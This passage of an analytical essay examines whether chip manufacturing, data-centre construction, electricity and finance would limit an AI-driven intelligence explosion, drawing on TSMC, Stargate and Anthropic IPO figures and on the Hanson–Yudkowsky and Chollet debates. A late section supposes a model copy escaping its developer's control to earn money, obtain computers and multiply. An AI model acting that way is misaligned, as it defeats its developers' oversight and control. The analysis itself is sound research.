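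In practice, companies mostly want their best model, which may be larger than the last one or reason for longer. The number of copies then grows much more slowly, and 80,000 Hours notes that it could even fall. MacAskill and Moorhouse regard 25-fold as an underestimate of the growth in research effort, because companies would choose fewer, smarter copies only if those achieved more. This argument assumes that the smarter models exist, but building them takes training runs and experiments, which need the same chips as the copies.

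## Industry evidence on designing and manufacturing chips

An AI company needs more or better chips to run more copies of its model and more experiments. If AI could supply those chips, a shortage of computing power might hold progress back only for a while. But AI would have to work through an industry where a handful of firms control the main steps, some of which take years.

### From a design to a finished chip

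Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design most of the world's AI chips. All but Huawei rely on TSMC to manufacture their chips; US export controls have cut Huawei off from TSMC. TSMC prints the circuits onto wafers, thin discs of silicon that each yield dozens of chips. Printing the finest patterns requires extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes.

The processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and processor into one unit in a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) points out that output can grow only as fast as the slowest of these steps.

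| Step | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Designing a chip | more than a year |
| Fabricating an advanced wafer | 14–20 weeks |
| From finished wafer to sold chip, including packaging | 8–14 weeks |
| Building a chip factory | 2–3 years |
| Bringing the factory up to full output | 1–2 years |
| Developing a new manufacturing process, building capacity for it and reaching high volume | 5–7 years |

The fabrication time is a 2021 estimate by the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components assumes the 8 to 14 weeks after fabrication. The factory times come from TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, as quoted by SemiWiki. Wei gave the figure for a new process, and said there are "no shortcuts", in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

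If an AI could design a chip in an afternoon, the first finished chips would still arrive about five to eight months later, even on existing production lines. AI might shorten that wait a little by catching defects sooner or scheduling the machines better. But the machines build up a wafer in layers, and they must finish each layer before starting the next. Research on new processes runs into the same delay, because engineers have to make test wafers to find out whether a change works.

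### What AI has done in chip design

Google has one of the longest public records of using AI to design AI chips. Engineers who lay out a chip have to fit memory blocks and circuits into a small area while keeping the wires between them short. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues treated this as a game in which their system placed the large blocks one at a time and scored higher for shorter wires and less crowding. They trained it on earlier chips first so that it did not have to learn each new one from scratch. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those of human engineers, who need months.

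Other specialists disputed the result. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues rebuilt the system and found that an older search method and a commercial design tool generally did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the rebuilt version had not been pre-trained on earlier chips and had used far less computing power. Google has since used its system, now called AlphaChip, in several generations of its own AI chips. That is good evidence that the layouts are fit to manufacture, but it doesn't show that the best conventional software would have done worse.

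Later work has applied AI to other parts of chip design. In 2025 AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind coding agent that cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent, also removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit used for matrix multiplication, and Google put the change into a forthcoming AI chip. Goldie and Mirhoseini have left to found Ricursive Intelligence, which aims to automate chip design. It raised $300 million in January 2026, which is evidence of investors' expectations rather than of what AI has achieved in the field.

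These examples show AI improving the chips on which later AI will run. None shows AI designing a leading chip from start to finish, and none involves the months of fabrication and packaging that follow. Even if AlphaChip is as good as Google says, it saves time on only one stage of design.

### Better designs and new manufacturing processes

Forethought points out that a chip designer can often have a new design printed on existing lines immediately. A new manufacturing process takes much longer. If ASML's researchers improve an EUV machine, ASML must build the new version and a chipmaker must install it before it can print chips. Chipmakers may also choose to wait. TSMC plans to adopt ASML's High-NA machines, its newest type, only in 2030, although some competitors are moving sooner. According to 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese-language account of TSMC's October 2026 results call, Wei expects the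 technology to be mature and cheap enough by then.

TSMC's next major process, A14, gives an idea of how much chips improve after the long wait. Compared with TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which entered volume production in late 2025, A14 will use 25 to 30 per cent less power at the same speed and fit nearly 20 per cent more circuitry into the same area. Volume production will start in 2028. New processes arrive more often than every five to seven years because TSMC develops several at once, but an idea that comes too late for A14 may have to wait for a later process.

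Some changes fall in between, such as TSMC's move from A14 to A13. A13 shrinks the same features to 97 per cent of their size, which saves about 6 per cent of the chip's area, and customers will be able to carry their A14 designs over to it. Even so, TSMC doesn't expect volume production of A13 until 2029.

A chip that uses 25 to 30 per cent less power for the same work does about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much work per watt. At that rate of progress, new processes would increase work per watt by 1.5 to 1.6 times in four years. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as its A100 from 2020. If earlier processes helped about as much as A14 will, more than half of that threefold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from better designs and packaging and from calculating with numbers that have fewer bits. This gives some support to the idea that AI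 could improve chips without waiting for new factories.

But one of those sources is nearly exhausted. Halving the bits used for each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and AI developers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further. AI chip designers would need to find other improvements of similar size, and past gains don't show that such improvements exist.

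### How fast the stock of chips is growing

Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips has grown by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the total had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by the end of 2025.

The computing power that chipmakers add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT, but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's October 2026 estimate. If that rate continues, growth in the total stock will also approach 2.5-fold a year. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

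Computing power has grown through both better chips and more chips. The performance of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If that still holds, the number of chips must also grow about 1.6-fold a year for total computing power to grow 2.5-fold, so each accounts for roughly half of the growth. AI could therefore speed up this growth considerably through better designs alone, but if factories stopped expanding, it would have to design chips much faster than people do now just to maintain the same growth rate.

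Rapid growth also helps new designs spread. When the stock of computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year, 60 per cent of it is less than a year old at the end of that year. A much better chip could soon make up most of the world's capacity, even though nobody can upgrade the chips already in use. If factories stopped expanding, each year's output would be a shrinking share of the stock, and new designs would spread more slowly.

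### The memory shortage

In late 2024, packaging was the main limit on the production of AI chips. TSMC responded by expanding its packaging capacity to 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, about five times as many as two years earlier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes how memory ran short instead as packaging became easier to get. All three memory makers had effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Customers had reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines and EUV machines.

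Newer chips need more memory, which makes the shortage worse. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. Memory rose from about half of the cost of AI chip components at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025. The same three firms supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles, so demand from AI has raised prices in those markets too. In July 2026 TSMC said that rising component prices were hurting its consumer business.

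Packaging also became scarce. In the same call, Wei said that capacity was so tight that it was limiting the growth of TSMC's customers, and he welcomed competition from other packaging firms. AI that doubled the output of one part of this chain would soon run into a shortage in another. The same problem stalls software progress when AI can improve only one of two algorithms.

Companies would buy more chips if they could, so the shortage is a binding limit. In October 2026 Wei said that the gap between supply and demand was still large and that he could not tell whether it would grow or shrink, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). Even so, the industry was still adding computing power at a rate that doubled every nine months.

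A software explosion might be over in about a year, too soon for most new factories to help. In that time, AI companies could get more chips mainly by outbidding other buyers. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used only about 12 per cent of the world's most advanced wafers for AI chips in 2025, so using all of them would have allowed about eight times as many AI processors. But the same four companies already took more than 90 per cent of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, according to Epoch AI, so outbidding the remaining buyers for those would have gained them very little. Memory makers can switch production from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory, leaving less for phones and computers, but extra processors are of little use until they do.

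### The case for an explosion driven by hardware

All this evidence comes from an industry that people run. Writing for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill argue that AI could change the industry enough to cause an intelligence explosion even if better software alone could not. They give rough odds that progress would accelerate once AI had fully automated each of three feedback loops: software, chip technology (the research done by firms such as Nvidia and TSMC) and chip production (building and running factories).

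| Loop | Main delay | Odds of acceleration from this loop alone | Possible gain before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | months | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | many months | 65% | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | years | 80% | 10⁵-fold using energy captured on Earth |

They put the odds at 75 per cent for software and chip technology together, and at 90 per cent for all three loops. These odds leave out regulation, conflict and other ways people might hold back progress, so the overall odds are lower.

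The case for the chip technology loop rests on past returns to hardware research. Each doubling of all research inputs has produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar, well above the threshold of one for acceleration. But AI would multiply only the thinking, and hardware research also needs laboratories and test production. If thinking and equipment combine with an elasticity of substitution of 1, as in the models of software research, progress accelerates as long as thinking has a weight of more than one-fifth, which seems likely. If equipment is harder to replace than that, a fixed stock of it would eventually end the acceleration, however high the past returns were.

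MacAskill accepts a version of this point in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which predicts that AI will speed up research least in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. Engineers can do much of chip design in simulation, so it should benefit sooner than the development of new manufacturing processes.

Physical limits are a weaker objection. Forethought thinks chips of the present kind could improve about a hundredfold, and that new technology could bring the total to about a millionfold before approaching Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. The limit is *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so each operation uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules, enough in principle to erase 240 million bits.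 After a millionfold improvement, it would use enough to erase about 240. Multiplying two short numbers might erase about that many, so Forethought's estimate is reasonable for ordinary circuits. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory go further.

Energy efficiency has recently improved by about 40 per cent a year. At that rate, a hundredfold gain would take 14 years and a millionfold gain 41. The limits are far enough away to allow a long acceleration, but that is not evidence that one will happen.

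The hardware loops could follow a software explosion or take its place. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, and the hardware loops start slowly some time later. In another, software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI can shorten the delays in chipmaking, so the hardware loops start fast. The first years of the two scenarios differ mainly in how much a very capable AI could speed up building and equipping a factory.

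### Robots that build factories and more robots

The chip production loop has the highest odds in Forethought's table because its returns are easy to understand. If a group of robots can build everything needed for a second group, including mines, factories and the robots themselves, twice as many robots can build twice as much, so the stock keeps doubling at a steady rate. If the robots also improve their own designs, each doubling takes less time than the last. Materials could become harder to extract, but Forethought argues that innovation has more than made up for this in the past.

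The argument is strong about the direction of growth, provided that robots really can do all the work, but it doesn't establish the starting speed. Suppose a round of factory building takes four years, from breaking ground to full output. Computing power growing 2.5-fold a year increases 39-fold in that time, so each round would have to multiply output by 39 just to match today's growth. Today's growth has come partly from AI chip production taking over factory capacity that used to serve other customers, and little of that capacity is left to take over in memory and packaging. A hardware explosion could therefore start with slower growth than today's.

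Cunningham and colleagues' model of the economic loops leaves out this delay. In the model, a 1 per cent rise in economic output immediately speeds up the accumulation of chips by 1 per cent, with no wait for a factory. This simplification is reasonable for studying whether growth would eventually accelerate, but it makes the model unsuitable for estimating when that would happen.

Forethought replies that AI would speed up the quickest steps first and then use the gains to shorten the slow ones. It also notes that fruit flies, brains included, can double in number within days, so physics doesn't require a computing machine to take years to reproduce. But Forethought acknowledges that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary software. The example is also weak evidence of how soon engineers could build anything comparable.

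So far the industry's delays have grown. Wei attributes the five to seven years that a new process now takes to the increasing complexity of the technology. He also has a commercial reason to stress the difficulty. Asked about competition from Samsung and Intel, he said a customer can't switch chipmakers the way it would switch shops to buy milk, because the customer and the new chipmaker need about five years to test the technology, prepare capacity and increase production together.

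TSMC's plans show that some of this time can shrink. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometre factory at its existing site in Tainan, with volume production due in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. TSMC already knows the process and the site, and may have begun some of the work before the announcement. Its second factory in Arizona is ahead of schedule. The building was complete by October 2026, but TSMC still needed until the third quarter of 2027 to install the machines and start production, a wait that robots able to put up buildings faster would not have removed.

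Heavy spending has not removed the dependence on specialist companies either. TSMC raised its planned investment for 2026 to between $60 billion and $64 billion, from about $41 billion in 2025, and said it foresaw no bottleneck in its own expansion because it orders machines well in advance. That statement covers only the growth TSMC has planned. A sudden tenfold increase would also require ASML and its suppliers to expand. Tesla and SpaceX have started their own chip factory project, Terafab, and have discussed working with TSMC, but Wei requires that TSMC run any factory they share.

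The specialists also decide for themselves how much to build. Wei said he believes what each customer tells him about future demand, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive is optimistic. So TSMC makes its own forecast, and checks the progress of customers' data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage. Even if AI companies were certain that an intelligence explosion was under way, they might still have to persuade a cautious supplier to risk tens of billions of dollars on it.

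## Industry evidence on data centres, electricity and finance

TSMC monitors its customers' data-centre construction because a chip is useless until it is installed and has power. Even if AI removed every delay in chipmaking, companies would still have to build data centres and find the money for them.

### From a chip to usable compute

An AI data centre starts with a site and permission to build on it. Electricity arrives at high voltage, and transformers reduce it for the servers that hold the chips. A fast network links the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one training run. Nearly all the electricity ends up as heat, so the building needs a large cooling system. Electricians and pipefitters have to install all of this.

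Power is often the hardest part to get. A grid operator has to check whether its lines and power stations can handle the new load, and may have to build more before it connects the site. A developer can avoid that wait by generating electricity on site, usually from gas, but then needs generators, a fuel supply and an emissions permit.

Public records cover most of the construction of Stargate Abilene, a very large data-centre site in Texas. It is part of Stargate, OpenAI's $500 billion data-centre programme. The developer Crusoe builds the site, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Latitude Media notes that construction in Texas had already begun when OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate at the White House in January 2025.

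Crusoe started the third and fourth buildings in March 2025 and planned to finish them a year later. They were still not running in June 2026, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. An Oracle post in April 2026 implied that only about 200 megawatts was operating. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that the last two buildings were delayed from July to November.

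According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the site had 824 megawatts of IT power (the power available to the computers) by 1 November. Epoch AI assumed in April that cooling and other overheads add about 50%, which would bring the total to about 1.2 gigawatts. The site cost an estimated $31.2 billion and has the computing power of about a million H100s, more than half of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. It reached that size about 21 months after the announcement, and most of the capacity seems to have arrived in the last five months.

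Other builders have been faster. Amazon began a data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time as Crusoe began Abilene. Cleanview found that the Indiana site had 500 megawatts by June 2025 and passed a gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had a fifth as much.

A second Stargate site, 20 kilometres from the first at Abilene, shows how better chips can ease a shortage of power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* projects that the site will have 1,400 megawatts of power and computing equivalent to 3.6 million H100s, at a cost of $53 billion. Each megawatt would cost about $38 million, roughly the same as at Abilene, but support twice as much computing.

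None of that computing was running in July 2026. The site's plans include 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of about 2.58 gigawatts, according to an air permit filing that Cleanview examined. That would be enough to run the whole site without the grid. In April, satellite images showed five buildings under construction but no generating equipment.

### How much electricity the growth requires

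The world's AI chips had the computing power of about 15 million H100s at the end of 2025. To multiply that total by 2.5 in a year, companies would have to add the equivalent of about 22 million more H100s, or 22 sites like Abilene. The new computers alone would need about 18 gigawatts at Abilene's efficiency, or about 9 gigawatts at Shackelford's.

For comparison, data centres of all kinds used 4.4 per cent of US electricity in 2023, an average of roughly 20 gigawatts. A 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, projected that this share would reach 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028.

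If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and chips become 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year, AI's demand for electricity grows about 1.8-fold a year. Faster chip production would raise that rate unless efficiency also improved faster. Even if AI relieved the chip shortage, companies could therefore still have to wait for electricity.

Local opposition also stops projects. In a Gallup poll cited by AIAIAI.FYI, 71 per cent of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American projects cancelled because of local pushback in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years. At Abilene's price per gigawatt, $85 billion would pay for a little over two gigawatts, so cancellations have slowed the industry but have not come close to stopping it.

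OpenAI has seven Stargate sites in the United States. Epoch AI thinks there is still time to finish them by 2029, but expects trouble with finance and equipment. It notes that OpenAI has already pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and that Lordstown, Ohio, where one of the sites is located, has banned future data centres. A more capable model might help engineers design a site, but they would still need permission to build it.

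### The loop from revenue to compute

Better AI earns more revenue, the revenue pays for more compute, and the compute makes better AI. Benjamin Todd, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, considers the evidence for this loop stronger than that for the software loop. A company with twice the compute can run twice as many copies of its model and train a smarter one, so its revenue might more than double. In recent years the leading companies' compute has grown about three- to fourfold a year and their revenue about four- to fivefold.

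Cunningham and colleagues work out when this loop and the software loop together are strong enough for progress to keep accelerating. With single letters in place of their symbols, the condition is

*pq/β + v(t + d) + vq(e + k)/β > 1*

As in the Jones equation, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The other letters are elasticities.

| Symbol | A 1 per cent rise in … | … raises this by the given percentage |
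|---|---|---|
| *p* | AI capability | the pace of algorithmic improvement |
| *q* | algorithmic efficiency | AI capability |
| *v* | AI capability | revenue |
| *t* | training compute | AI capability |
| *d* | training data | AI capability |
| *e* | experimental compute | the pace of algorithmic improvement |
| *k* | compute for running AI researchers | the pace of algorithmic improvement |

The first term, *pq/β*, is the software loop on its own. The second, *v(t + d)*, covers the extra revenue from a better model that pays for training compute and data, which improve the next model without new algorithms. The third, *vq(e + k)/β*, covers revenue that a company spends on experiments and on running AI researchers, who find better algorithms. If a better model earned no extra revenue, *v* would be zero and only the software loop would remain.

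The formula applies when β is above zero and the second term is below 1. It also assumes that purchases of compute and data rise in step with revenue. "Revenue" can mean one company's sales or the output of the whole economy.

Cunningham and colleagues have not estimated the economic terms, but their other figures allow a rough calculation. They estimated a productivity gain of 9 per cent per index point against a threshold of 15, which makes the first term about 0.6. They also assume that training compute and algorithms affect capability equally, so *t* equals *q*, and that *r* is 1. Suppose further that extra data adds nothing and that compute makes up two-thirds of research effort. The condition then becomes

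*0.6 + 1.67w > 1*

where *w* is the percentage rise in revenue from a 1 per cent rise in effective compute. Progress accelerates if *w* is above roughly a quarter. If AI has made researchers only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, as METR's survey of technical workers suggests, the software loop is weaker and *w* has to be above about 0.4 to 0.5. Either way, the economic loops could turn a software loop that fades on its own into one that accelerates.

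### Testing the loop on Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to publish its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026. On 2 November, it added its third-quarter results in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026). Revenue for the quarter was $17 billion, twelve times as much as a year earlier. But *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that quarterly growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third. The increase in dollars also fell, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion.

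These figures give a rough value for *w*. Anthropic's models have improved by about 29 index points a year. If 4.5 points correspond to one doubling of effective compute, as on Epoch AI's index, effective compute doubled 6.4 times in a year while revenue doubled 3.6 times. That makes *w* about 0.56, which is high enough for acceleration under either threshold. For the third quarter alone, *w* is about 0.34, which is high enough only if the software loop is as strong as the fourfold productivity figure implies.

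Both values are probably too high because the calculation attributes all of the revenue to better models, when some of it came from customers finding new uses for existing abilities or from business that Anthropic won from competitors. Winning a rival's customers strengthens a company's own loop but doesn't give the industry as a whole more money for chips.

The slowdown has two possible explanations. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in its original filing that customer demand has exceeded its available compute. If a shortage of chips held back sales, more chips would bring more revenue, and the loop between compute and revenue is working. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts more weight on strong competition and on customers' dislike of several Claude models. In that case, extra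 chips alone would have helped less. Price cuts and discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, so some of the benefit of better AI went to customers instead of paying for compute.

Anthropic's operating loss of $567 million included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, so the loss is weaker evidence against the loop than it may seem. For each dollar it spent on compute and infrastructure, Anthropic earned about 63 cents of revenue in 2025 and $1.83 in the first half of 2026.

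The more informative cost is the $5 billion that Anthropic spent on compute under short-term contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under long contracts. An AI company can therefore get more computers quickly, but mostly by paying a premium for machines that already exist and that someone else could have used.

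### Who pays for the compute

By November Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure and some of it over two decades. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion of that is due within twelve months. At its third-quarter level, Anthropic's revenue would be $68 billion a year, which would not cover even these payments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected compute payments that are not included in the total.

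Anthropic can afford the first year. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its shares began trading on 19 November after a record sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The sale ultimately raised $93.5 billion, and a private sale to suppliers and investors including Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom raised another $26 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Together, these funds would cover about 30 per cent of the commitments. The rest has to come from customers or further fundraising.

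Anthropic also depends on other firms' ability to borrow. In the first half of 2026 it spent only $482 million on property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started. Landlords and developers use its promise to pay rent to raise money for construction. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Broadcom, Google and Amazon may together provide up to $77 billion of financing.

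Forlini also describes how Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic's compute, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warns investors that these companies could put their own need for compute first. If Anthropic's growth stalled, they could lose a customer and the value of their Anthropic shares at the same time, and might become less willing to finance the next data centre just when Anthropic needed help.

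Some of the power contracts make it hard to cut back because they run for 20 years and require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Its equipment leases with Broadcom last five years. Global Data Center Hub points out that a lender can recover some money from chips if a tenant fails, but a gas plant built for one customer is worth little without that customer.

Investors can also speed up the loop, because they pay for compute before revenue arrives. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' budgets have come mostly from outside investment, so spending depends on what investors expect AI to earn. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan relies on "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Investors are therefore already paying for compute partly because they expect self-improvement to work.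 If they stopped expecting this, they could cut funding even while the models kept improving.

OpenAI relies on investors even more. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss was about $14 billion, 24 times Anthropic's, although the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier.

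### Could AI companies run out of money to spend?

Compute cannot grow much faster than the world economy forever. Cunningham and colleagues list this limit among the best evidence against acceleration. They describe it as the possibility that "we 'run out of GDP'", meaning that productivity may not grow fast enough to support the investment.

Abilene cost about $31,000 for each H100's worth of computing. At that price, multiplying the world's stock of computing by 2.5 in a year would cost about $690 billion, or 0.6 per cent of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. If compute keeps growing at that rate from 2026, and a dollar buys 1.6 times as much of it each year, spending would rise by 56 per cent a year, pass 5 per cent of today's world output in 2031 and exceed all of it before 2040. Growth in compute must therefore slow at some point, unless chips get cheaper much faster or economic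 growth speeds up.

Capital markets could impose a limit earlier. Anthropic's record share sale raised only about a tenth of what the company has promised to spend. Todd thinks it quite likely that AI progress will continue but perhaps slow gradually after 2028, as computing power becomes harder to expand, and that a software explosion will follow in the 2030s.

The main reply is that AI will make the economy grow faster and so pay for its own expansion. If a chip that costs $2 an hour to run could do the work of a skilled employee, it might earn $20 an hour or more, and investors would have a strong incentive to fund more chips. Todd describes Epoch AI's GATE model, in which AI can initially do 10 per cent of economically important tasks and the proceeds are reinvested in computer hardware. On the model's default assumptions, the economy doubles within five years. After 15 years it is 30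 times larger and growing by 50 per cent a year.

This reply is right that the limit can move, but it would not move far at first. If spending on compute rises by 56 per cent a year, doubling the size of the economy postpones the 5 per cent mark by only about a year and a half. To remove the limit, the economy would have to grow as fast as the spending, and in GATE the economy comes close to doing so only after 15 years. AI that earned $20 for every $2 of running costs would also be far more profitable than today's AI, since Anthropic took in a little over $2 of revenue for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026.

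### Years of construction, months of software progress

In most scenarios that worry people, a software explosion takes from a few months to about a year. The table shows how long companies have recently needed to expand their computing by other means.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Selling shares to the public (Anthropic) | 24 days from public filing to first trading |
| Getting compute under multi-year contracts (Anthropic) | 12–18 months |
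| Putting up two more buildings on an existing site (Abilene) | more than 15 months |
| Taking a site from announcement to 824 megawatts of IT power (Abilene) | about 21 months, with construction already under way |
| Reaching 5 per cent of world output at the growth rates above | about 5 years |

Money can be raised faster than the others can be obtained, although Anthropic began preparing for the sale well before the public filing. But in the short run, spending more can only move existing computers from one user to another. A leading company could gain a lot of computing capacity by outbidding its rivals, as Anthropic did on a small scale in the third quarter, but the world's total capacity would hardly change.

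Any new data centre that opened during a one-year intelligence explosion would almost certainly have been under construction when the explosion began. The supply of chips would still grow during the year, because companies have already ordered enormous amounts of compute and deliveries would continue. But companies could not build more data centres in response to the explosion within that year, so compute would grow at roughly the rate that managers and lenders had settled on a year or two earlier, based on their guesses about how much AI would earn.

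An acceleration that lasted several years, by contrast, would give companies time to build in response. Its pace would then depend on how quickly they could get power, permits and loans.

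## Whether a model could grow without its developer's machines

Expanding the supply of computing requires firms that sell to one another and investors who fund them. But a finished AI model is a file of weights that any sufficiently large computer can run. If a copy escaped its developer's control, it might earn money, obtain computers and run more copies of itself without a company supplying chips, funds or staff.

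Three outcomes are possible for such a system, and discussions often run them together.

- **Surviving** means that at least one copy keeps running.
- **Multiplying** means that the number of copies grows.
- **Becoming more capable** means that later versions can do things the first could not.

Recursive self-improvement requires a model to become more capable, so copying itself does not count. A million copies can do more work than one, but each is only as capable as the original.

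### Hanson's argument from the wider economy

Robin Hanson doubts that a small part of the economy can outgrow the rest on its own. *Dreams of Autarky* (Hanson 1999) argues that futurists expect an unrealistic degree of autarky, or self-sufficiency. They imagine space colonies, tiny factories and thinking machines that need little from anyone else, whereas people became rich by specialising and trading. Progress in one technology can also depend on growth elsewhere. For example, smaller chips keep getting harder to design, but a richer world can spend more on designing them. For one group's technology to outgrow everything else, its progress would have to depend only on advances within that technology. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

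Hanson's main historical example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, is a team led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In the 1960s the team built computer tools to help it build better tools, and in 1968 it showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It had a long lead in the most powerful technology of the century, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, as well as a few big ones.

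Hanson also estimated that, in Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI's capability would have to double about sixty times for it to go from unimportant to stronger than the rest of the world. He understood Yudkowsky to mean that this would happen within roughly a week. The world economy, which Hanson thought was doubling every fifteen years, would take 900 years to double that many times. Yudkowsky replied that he expected an AI to take some years to reach a critical point, and then to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology.

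Yudkowsky agreed that supply chains matter. He guessed that nobody in 1950 could have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back in time, because computing relies on a chain of chip factories. A machine that could make everything it needed, including copies of itself, would be different because it would have "swallowed" its supply chain. Such a machine still doesn't exist, and a handful of specialist firms control the main steps of chipmaking, so on hardware the evidence favours Hanson. On software, Yudkowsky expected an AI to improve itself to near the limits of the hardware it already had, which would require no new factories.

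The best reply to Hanson is that a system inside a company doesn't have to be self-sufficient. Claude can speed up Anthropic's research while Anthropic buys chips, hires people and sells to customers. Hanson's argument is therefore strong against a model growing alone, but much weaker against a software explosion inside a company that trades with others. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their incidental predictions, concludes that Hanson probably did a little better, though the result could be anywhere from a tie to a clear win.

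### Chollet's argument from the environment

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, raised a broader objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is always part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment and a culture. A clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would not invent much. On this view, improving the brain alone cannot make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, just as speeding up one conveyor belt cannot raise a factory's output. Chollet held that civilisation as a whole designs AI, and that when one part improves, other parts become bottlenecks.

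Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by his organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He accepted that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but pointed out that this doesn't show it needs a lot. Human players built up their knowledge of the board game Go over many generations, but the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed all of them after playing against itself for three days. Yudkowsky also argued that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, and that this is why the world economy has kept growing.

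The Go example proves less than he wanted. The rules of Go give a program a perfect and nearly instant simulation of the game, but nobody can simulate a chip factory or a market that way. AI research lies in between, because researchers can run tests but need chips to do it, so Chollet's objection becomes the familiar one about the compute that experiments need.

Yudkowsky allowed for that bottleneck in his own guesses. He suggested that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster, progress might speed up only 50 times. If processors became a thousand times faster but the researchers stayed the same, it would speed up at most five times. In the constant-elasticity formula with σ at 1, the first guess implies a weight on labour of about 0.57, almost the same as the 0.55 in Greenblatt's model.

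Chollet's argument is stronger when applied to a model on its own. Inside a company, the model works in an environment people built for AI research, with clusters, data, test results and colleagues. Outside the company, it would first have to build a poorer version of that environment.

### Salvaggio's question about the "self"

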